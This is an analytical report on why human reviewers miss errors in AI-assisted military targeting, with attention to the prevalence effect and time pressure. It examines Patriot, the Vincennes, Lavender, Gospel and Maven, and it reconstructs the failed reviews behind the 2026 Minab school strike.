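The prevalence effect implies that when better software makes fewer errors, reviewers may miss a larger share of them. In the earlier invented example, software made 100 errors in 1,000 nominations, and the reviewer caught 40 of them. Suppose an upgrade reduces the errors to ten, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees one, catches only 20 per cent. The last column assumes the reviewer's d′ is unchanged.

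| Per 1,000 nominations | 10% wrong | 1% wrong, reviewer unchanged | 1% wrong, reviewer less ready to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Errors left after review | 60 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 45 | 50 | 13 |

The better software is still much safer. For every 1,000 nominations, it leaves eight errors after review instead of 60, and would leave only ten without review. But review now prevents two wrongful strikes, down from 40.

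The improvement can disappear if the command uses the software to nominate more targets. With 10,000 nominations at the new error rate, 80 errors would get past the reviewer, more than got through in 1,000 nominations under the old system. The reviewer's changed habits also matter if the software gets worse again, for example after a move to unfamiliar terrain. If 100 nominations in 1,000 were wrong and the reviewer still caught only 20 per cent, 80 errors would remain instead of 60. The reviewer might adjust in time, but would first have to notice the errors.

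Some of the change in the reviewer's threshold is reasonable. The original threshold was ideal for someone who thought a wrongful strike was about 2.4 times as bad as a lost target. If that person knew that only 1 per cent of nominations were wrong, their ideal threshold would catch even fewer than 20 per cent of the wrong ones, about one in forty. A commander who finds that unacceptable must think a wrongful strike is far more than 2.4 times as bad as a lost target, and should tell the reviewers so.

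### Too little time

A short time limit can make an error undetectable. If a warehouse's traffic record takes four minutes to open, even a skilled and suspicious reviewer cannot use it with only two minutes per file. Reports from Gaza describe checks of about 20 seconds, which may be enough to see that a "launcher" is a water tanker but not to identify who is carrying a phone.

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested time pressure in a simulated baggage-screening task. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray, and worked alone or with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid gave its answer before people inspected the image, and time pressure reduced performance with or without the aid. In a second experiment, the aid gave its answer after people had inspected the image themselves, and time pressure reduced performance only among people working alone.

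That result supports having reviewers look at the evidence before they see the software's answer. But overall performance includes the items the software got right, so the result does not show that hurried people are good at catching its mistakes. In both experiments, people using the software mostly did worse than it would have done alone.

Other evidence suggests that people follow a machine more when they are rushed. In the face-matching experiment, where people followed labels they should have ignored, time pressure increased their reliance on those labels. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's answer when they had less time. None of these experiments involved target files. In that work, checks that draw on a separate source often take the longest, so a hurried reviewer has the most reason to skip them.

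More time helps only if people use it to check. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, participants could take as long as they liked but hurried through statements on which the AI seemed certain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets. Forcing them to wait before answering did not eliminate the prevalence effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at.

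### When an objection takes more work

Reviewers may also approve a doubtful file because rejecting it takes extra work. Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers. Participants saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. Half of the participants also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect.

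People who had to supply the right value flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent for the others. The added work seems to have made people less ready to reject figures. Some may have been avoiding the typing, while others may have looked for the right value and found that the AI's figure was correct.

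In American vetting, agencies are already asked for a rationale only when they disagree with a file. If analysts respond as the online workers did, this rule will reduce both unfounded and sound objections.

Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that one group flags errors and another corrects them. A target reviewer could send back a file with a brief note on what looks wrong, and a colleague could work out what the building is. A command could instead require a written reason for every approval, which would make approving as much work as objecting. The experiment tested neither arrangement, and the second would slow the review of every file.

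The kind of error affected detection more than the typing did. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Similarly, a target reviewer who spots a mistyped coordinate may miss a building's protected status if they do not know what makes it protected.

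A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Among the 1,230 people who had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of it missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. Choosing sceptical reviewers might therefore help, although the AI in this experiment was wrong in four of the seven tables that counted, and scepticism helps most when the AI is often wrong.

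### Breaks, rotation and workload caps

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for the effects of a long shift. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in both detection and reaction speed. Short breaks would be a small burden on a targeting cell, but people in these experiments were watching for brief signals, and the benefit may be smaller for analysts who work through files at their own pace.

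Rotation is less certain to help. Moving an analyst from one screen to another may relieve boredom, but the students in the drone simulation were already switching between seven tasks and still got worse at identifying tanks. Moving to a different job away from the screen would be closer to a break. The next analyst would also have to learn the background to a file that the first already knew. Rotation does not address the rarity of errors, because the replacement will be just as used to seeing correct nominations.

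A workload cap preserves the time available to review each file. Suppose a command receives 1,000 nominations in a day, roughly the number of targets that American forces reportedly struck on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran. At ten minutes each, review would take 167 hours, or 28 analysts each reviewing for six hours a shift. With seven analysts, each file would get two and a half minutes. A cap of 36 files per analyst would keep reviews at ten minutes, but the seven analysts would get through only 252 files, and the other 748 would have to wait. If the command allows unreviewed nominations to go forward when the queue is full, the cap will limit the analysts' workload but won't make mistaken strikes less likely.

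Breaks and caps would probably do little about the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues describe a change of instructions that eliminated it in a laboratory search. The researchers asked people to pick out the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People frequently picked the target when there was one, but they also picked something in every image without one. When another team added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the prevalence effect returned. In targeting, the equivalent would be asking reviewers for the weakest piece of evidence in every file. That might direct their attention to the fault, but someone would still have to decide whether it was serious enough to reject the target.

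### Seeded errors

If reviewers miss errors because they seldom see any, a command can add seeded errors to their workload. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary displays. In one version of the test, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T and revealed its position after each answer. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10 to 25 per cent, and the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

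Later experiments had two possible targets, a T and an O. In one of them, seeding raised the detection rate from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often in the seeded displays. They did not examine more items before giving up. When all the seeded displays contained the same letter, people became no better at finding the other.

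Seeding one kind of error may not help reviewers catch other kinds, which is a serious limit for targeting. If a command seeds its nominations only with mislabelled vehicles, reviewers may get better at spotting those but still miss barracks that have become clinics. The seeded errors would need to include wrong identities, misplaced coordinates and outdated records, each often enough for reviewers to expect it.

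Seeding also takes time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 real nominations are wrong, and a command wants 10 per cent of the files reviewers check to contain errors. It would have to add 100 seeded errors, so reviewers would check 1,100 files, 110 of them wrong. If this returned the reviewer in the table to the original threshold, they would catch four of the ten real errors instead of two, but reject about 37 more correct nominations. The change would be worthwhile if a wrongful strike was more than about 18 times as bad as a lost target.

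Becker and colleagues' results suggest a better trade-off, because their students found more targets without raising more false alarms. But the letters in their study were easy to tell apart once people looked at them, unlike target files. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier method, which inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, did increase false alarms. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read the images.

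### What targeting could borrow from airports

Airports already seed errors on a large scale. In many countries, baggage screeners use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the software immediately reveals that the image was artificial. Becker and colleagues describe the system as both training screeners and measuring the share of projected threats they detect. Screeners who fall below a set standard in a month must take remedial training.

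In the cited research, airports that used the system had higher detection rates than airports that did not, and screeners found their work more engaging. However, airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified. The score covers only the kinds of threat in the image library and does not count false alarms. Screeners may also learn to recognise the artificial pictures.

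A targeting version would need more elaborate material, because a wrong nomination has to be plausible across a whole folder of photographs, maps, dates and intelligence reports, whereas an airport can paste a gun into one image. One way to make such a file would be to take a well-verified nomination and change a single element, for instance by replacing a recent photograph with one taken before the building became a school. At least one source available to the reviewer must contradict the altered file, since otherwise the reviewer could reject it only by luck. The test would also need verified correct nominations, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

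The system must also keep the seeds out of real operations by removing each one as soon as the reviewer answers, before the file can reach a legal adviser, a commander or another database. Someone outside the reviewing team should keep the list of seeds and confirm their removal. Reviewers must treat every suspicious file as real, even if they think it is a test.

Immediate feedback would be valuable, but one reviewer's monthly score is imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors in a month, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. A monthly pass mark like the one in airports would therefore fail some good reviewers and pass some poor ones. Pooling the results of ten reviewers would narrow the range to about 50 to 70 per cent, enough to detect a large fall in the team's performance after a software upgrade or a change in shift length.

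## What do Patriot, Aegis, Maven and Israel's systems in Gaza show?

The experiments suggest that people accept more of a machine's errors when they have little time or little evidence to check against. A few military cases can be compared with these findings. In 2003, American crews let the Patriot air defence system shoot down friendly aircraft. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an airliner although their ship's Aegis radar data were correct. Israel's targeting software in Gaza and the American Maven system are closer to target review, because they help to find people, buildings and vehicles on the ground. They are also harder to judge, because most of the public evidence on them comes from journalists and their sources, whereas official investigators examined the two air defence cases.

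### Patriot in 2003

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them as aircraft or kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a crew that does nothing has in effect approved the target.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile.

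In the first incident, the software labelled a track as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The crew had little to check the label against. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone", as the Defense Science Board put it.

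The second incident happened after commanders had added a human check. Hawley describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. While searching for the non-existent target, the missile's seeker detected the F-18.

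The check failed because the officer did not realise which action counted as approval. He had not yet decided to attack, so this was not really a case of a reviewer approving a wrong nomination.

Time was short in both incidents. Hawley explains that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to control directly. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the shootdowns, described the crews' job as a day of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

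The setting also made false alarms likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. Two of the eleven actual engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

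Hawley traces that trust to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it cut crews' training and experience. He had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. In his account, training before 2003 consisted largely of rote drills, and the crews did what those drills had taught them. They also had almost nothing to check the label against. For both reasons, the shootdowns are weak evidence about individual automation bias.

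An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 incident because it judged that he had enough information to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight bias. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software.

The Army has since taught trainees to question the system's classifications and has added oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. He gave no counts, but his account suggests that teaching people to question a machine does not prepare them for errors they have never seen.

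### The USS Vincennes in 1988

Aegis is a combat system that combines a warship's radar, displays and weapons. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

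The Iran Air airliner was sending a civilian transponder code, and the radar showed it climbing. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data.

One reading did suggest that the aircraft was military. An operator checking its transponder received a military code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had set the equipment to the airfield's range and that setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away.

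Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its answer, but the official investigation contradicts this. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to make that judgement. The crew therefore disregarded or misread data rather than rejecting a machine's advice, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

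The operator wrongly announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and the crew entered that identification into the system. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. A sailor looked for it in the published flight schedule but did not find it. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018) attributes this partly to dim lighting, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

A petty officer then began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. The large shared screens could not show altitude in real time, so the captain could not see the mistake there. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether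 they had concluded this independently.

The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner. He knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, while also directing the gun battle. Once the aircraft was within about ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

There are two explanations for the false reports of a descent. The investigation's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of an attack misperceives whatever does not fit. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, favoured this explanation. Cox describes a confusion of track numbers, in which the computers gave the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet that was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, he received an accurate report about the jet instead of the airliner. A better display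 might have prevented this confusion, but it would not necessarily have helped someone who was misreading a clear display.

Senior officers also disagreed about whether the mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield, had not answered warnings and would have remained "assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label. If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude probably would not have saved the airliner.

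David Carlson, commander of the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily with no radar emissions typical of an F-14, and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its superior radar, had better information. Carlson read his own instruments correctly but deferred to another ship's equipment, which is different from accepting a wrong machine output. A targeting analyst might also withhold a sound objection if a more advanced system seemed to disagree.

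### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets. The Israeli military credits it with finding enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), but critics call it unproven. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, many of them selected with AI. A former intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* called Gospel "a mass assassination factory". This evidence does not show how carefully anyone reviewed Gospel's nominations.

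The more detailed allegations about human review concern Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, citing anonymous intelligence sources. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians and was relied on most heavily in the first weeks of the war.

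Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) repeats the central claims that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the person was male. Officers reportedly did this although they knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases, a figure based on a sample. It also says that some of the people marked had only a loose connection to a militant group.

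If that account is accurate, the check could have caught very few errors, because it would have exposed a wrong nomination only when the person was a woman or girl. It could not have distinguished a fighter from a male relative using the fighter's phone. If, for example, women and girls made up 5 per cent of the wrong nominations, a perfect check of sex alone would have detected only that 5 per cent.

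Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each would take about 206 hours, while ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours. Thirty analysts working six hours a day could have completed those longer reviews in about five weeks, so longer checks were possible in principle, but they would have slowed the campaign. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays interviews from The Guardian, quotes a source who felt he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Sources also described constant pressure to find more targets. They said that before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off.

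The Israeli military rejected the allegations on the day they appeared. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the military said it does not use AI to designate people as targets. The military called Lavender "simply a database". In its full response, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently.

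The two accounts are partly compatible, since a database can produce a list of suspects and officers can skip a check that their orders require. They conflict over what reviewers did in practice. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, argued that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems, but suggested that the evidence pointed to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

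Later in 2024, Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post described disagreements within the Israeli military over the standards for such targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite her article in their 2026 paper and conclude that the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

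That judgement deserves some weight, but they make it in a footnote about a controversy they call beyond the scope of their paper, and they present no new evidence on how long the checks took. Their explanation does not rule out short checks either, since a commander who accepts more doubtful targets may also accept a quicker review.

An officer ordered to confirm only that a target is male may follow that order while privately distrusting the software. Wrong nominations would then get through because of a policy about acceptable error, and training officers to resist automation bias would make little difference. A stricter policy could require evidence from a second source, or a higher score before Lavender's output reached a reviewer.

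### Maven's accuracy

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to detect objects in drone footage with computer vision. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that American analysts identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven. These figures are now out of date, and separate accuracy scores like these are little evidence of how well analysts detect Maven's errors when they review its output.

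If the analysts and the software judged the same 100 images, Maven would be wrong about 40 and the analysts about 16. The analysts would be right about only 24 of Maven's 40 errors, or 60 per cent, if all 16 of their mistakes fell on images that Maven also got wrong, and about all 40 if none did. The true share is probably nearer the lower end, because blurred images are often hard for both software and people to judge. This range applies to analysts who work without the machine's answer. Seeing a wrong label first could lower their detection rate further, as it did for many of the radiologists in the mammography experiment.

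Early versions of Maven did much worse. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent. "Detection accuracy" could mean that the software missed most objects, that most of its detections were false, or some mixture of the two. Reviewers can reject false detections, but they aren't shown the objects the software missed.

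Published figures on the newer Maven Smart System mostly concern speed and staffing. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that one American corps, using the system with about twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A smaller staff may work well, but it also has fewer people who might notice a mistake. In 2026, the Pentagon moved to make the system a permanent programme across the armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that the strike on a school in Minab that year increased scrutiny of the Pentagon's wider use of AI in targeting.

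A correct detection can still contribute to a disputed attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid in October 2019 on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. While most American surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

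A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The American military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is over whether the people inside were a threat, which a vehicle detector cannot determine. Shabibi does not report what the commander could see of them or how long he had to decide. But without the software's detection, nobody would have faced that decision at that moment. Measuring how often reviewers reject false detections would miss this risk, so a command would also need to record how often people treat a correct detection of an object as evidence of hostile intent.

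### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven reached American forces at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's reporting. Shabibi's investigation, a joint project of The Intercept and the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
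|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this measure, the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

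The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. The share went from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), a rise of about six percentage points. With so few strikes, the margin of error is about eleven points, so chance alone could explain the rise.

The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed in 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of the country an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors.

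Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and civilian deaths without Maven. Maven could also have contributed, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. Their effects may also have combined, with Maven producing nominations that the old rules would have blocked. Comparing strikes before and after December 2017 cannot separate these effects.

A better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, in the same area and under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Researchers could also look at the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival, though those months probably had too few strikes to support a conclusion.

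The death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary, estimates that American actions killed 91 to 167 civilians, counting only cases that American forces had confirmed or that at least two credible sources had reported. American forces had confirmed five deaths. The minimum figures in the table add up to 104, more than the summary's 91, so they probably include some reports with weaker support.

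Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they could not have shown a benefit either, because the totals could look the same if the software had prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused many more.

### What incident records leave out

Cases like these can establish how a failure happened. One well-documented case was enough to show that trained people can overlook correct data on their own consoles, and another that an officer can trigger an attack without meaning to. A single case is much weaker evidence of how much a mistake mattered, as the disagreement between Crowe and Crist shows, and it cannot establish how common the mistake is.

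None of these cases gives a detection rate, because the errors that reviewers caught mostly went unreported. The two Patriot shootdowns could have happened if crews stopped 98 out of 100 wrong classifications, or if there were only two and crews missed both. Hawley mentions reports of close calls in the 1991 war, but close calls rarely lead to a public investigation.

The reported 10 per cent error for Lavender describes the nominations before review, so it does not show how many of the wrong ones officers rejected. The error among approved targets would have been 10 per cent if officers had approved every nomination, and about 5 per cent if they had rejected half of the wrong ones and kept all the correct ones.

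Investigators could reconstruct the events on the Vincennes second by second because the ship had recorded its data, and the tapes contradicted what crew members remembered seeing. A similar log of how long each officer kept a Lavender file open and which sources they consulted could settle the dispute over the 20-second checks. To calculate a detection rate, someone would also have to establish which of the people in those files were militants.

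## Why did review fail to stop the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, and American target data still listed it as military. In March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in the New York Times that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*).

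Airwars (2026) has identified by name at least 157 people killed in the strike, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. This is the best-supported minimum, because its researchers matched names against independent sources. The prosecutor of Minab County gave a total of 156 in April, including an unborn child. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 deaths, and other Iranian officials at least 175.

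The Pentagon does not seem to have released the report of its investigation. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter that summarises a Bloomberg investigation, that the report had been nearly complete for months by 20 September. Most of what is known about the review therefore comes from anonymous officials, who disagree on some important points.

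### A school listed as part of a naval base

The error had been visible in satellite images for years. Barnes and colleagues report that a fence separated the building from the base by 2016. The images also showed three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The nearby watchtowers were gone. In Erfan's summary, the new walls and entrances were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings.

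The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless passed the building to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code marking it as a military target. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. The agency's main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a republished Guardian article, a former senior defence official says analysts may not recheck an entry until someone considers a strike. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the agency, which gave more attention to Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

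A reviewer with a recent photograph could have caught this error, because a photograph can show that a building is a school, even though it can't show whether a warehouse holds flour or shells. But the reviewer would have had to check what each building was for, since the mistake concerned one aimpoint among several. The naval base was still there, and the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* found that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. A reviewer who asked only whether the site was a Revolutionary Guard base would have correctly answered yes.

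American standards recommend re-examining aimpoints every five years. At least one re-examination would have been due between 2017 and the strike, and it should have raised that question. The Decoder reports that analysts reviewed the building several times but that nobody updated the database.

It is less clear what those analysts saw. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military. This is plausible for the compound as a whole, but a painted sports field would look odd on a naval base even without an older image for comparison. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If that is right, it dated from about 2019, when the playground was already there. The reviewers would then have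 missed evidence that was on their screens, perhaps because they had already accepted the label, or because nobody enlarged that part of the image.

### The analyst who noticed

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. An American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who develop targets did not know.

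A later reviewer could have found the note only by searching the other tool, and nothing in the target file would have prompted that search. Formal vetting might have found the note if the agency holding it had searched its own records before voting. Linking the tools so that a target entry is suspended whenever an analyst reports a change of use would be more dependable, because it would work even if every later reviewer was tired or rushed.

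The school should also have appeared on the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who led assessments of civilian harm at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the office responsible. An incomplete list can itself do harm, because an officer who checks the coordinates against it and finds no school has done the prescribed check and has a reason to stop looking.

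The school was easy to find outside the classified systems. Albergotti notes that Reuters came across it in Iranian business listings. A reviewer could have found it with an internet search, but would have needed a reason or an instruction to run one.

### The last checks before the strike

Human reviewers normally recheck a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, according to Albergotti's sources. If something looks wrong, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images and find changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this before the Minab strike. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, officers are expected to update them with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

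It is also unclear whether the target went through vetting, which is optional. Central Command did review its targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign.

CNN's reporting in July suggests that the system did produce a warning. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency",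 in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

If this account is accurate, the failure at this stage came mainly from a decision by commanders, who knew that some of the intelligence might be wrong and accepted the risk, much as a command in Gaza could have chosen to accept a known error rate. More attentive analysts would not have helped unless they had the authority or the time to act on the warnings.

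The warnings were probably also too general to single out the school. Intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old, so an alert about age would have appeared on many files, most of which may still have been correct. To find the wrong ones, analysts would have had to check current imagery for each target. At an assumed fifteen minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets, roughly the number that American forces struck in the first 24 hours, would have taken 250 hours, or 42 analysts working one six-hour shift. Barnes and colleagues write that the two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's regional and other major commands. Analysts could therefore have looked briefly at every building, provided that recent images existed and planners could wait a day or two. They would have seen a playground, but not a change of use inside a building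 that looked the same from above.

Planners did not take that time. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Staff can prepare files in advance, but according to Erfan's summary, they had far less time to finalize the list than in past conflicts. In experiments, people under time pressure have tended to rely more on a machine's answer.

A live view of the compound that morning might have been the last chance to stop the strike. The school had begun calling parents to collect their children after bombs fell on Tehran, and some had already arrived. Whether American forces had such a view is not public.

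### The staff who were no longer there

No official responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg. Crootof (2026) recounts in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for such work after 2022. Under Hegseth, it cut this staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20.

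The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises the whole department, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Central Command's own team lost a larger share of its staff, going from ten people to one, according to its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper.

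Such staff might well have found the school. A target analyst opens the file to confirm what the enemy does in a building, whereas a civilian-harm officer wants to know who lives, works and studies nearby, and so has reason to check maps, local listings and the no-strike list. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts teams that advise on the civilian environment among the improvements American forces had made to their targeting in recent years. Misidentification was also a known danger. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan.

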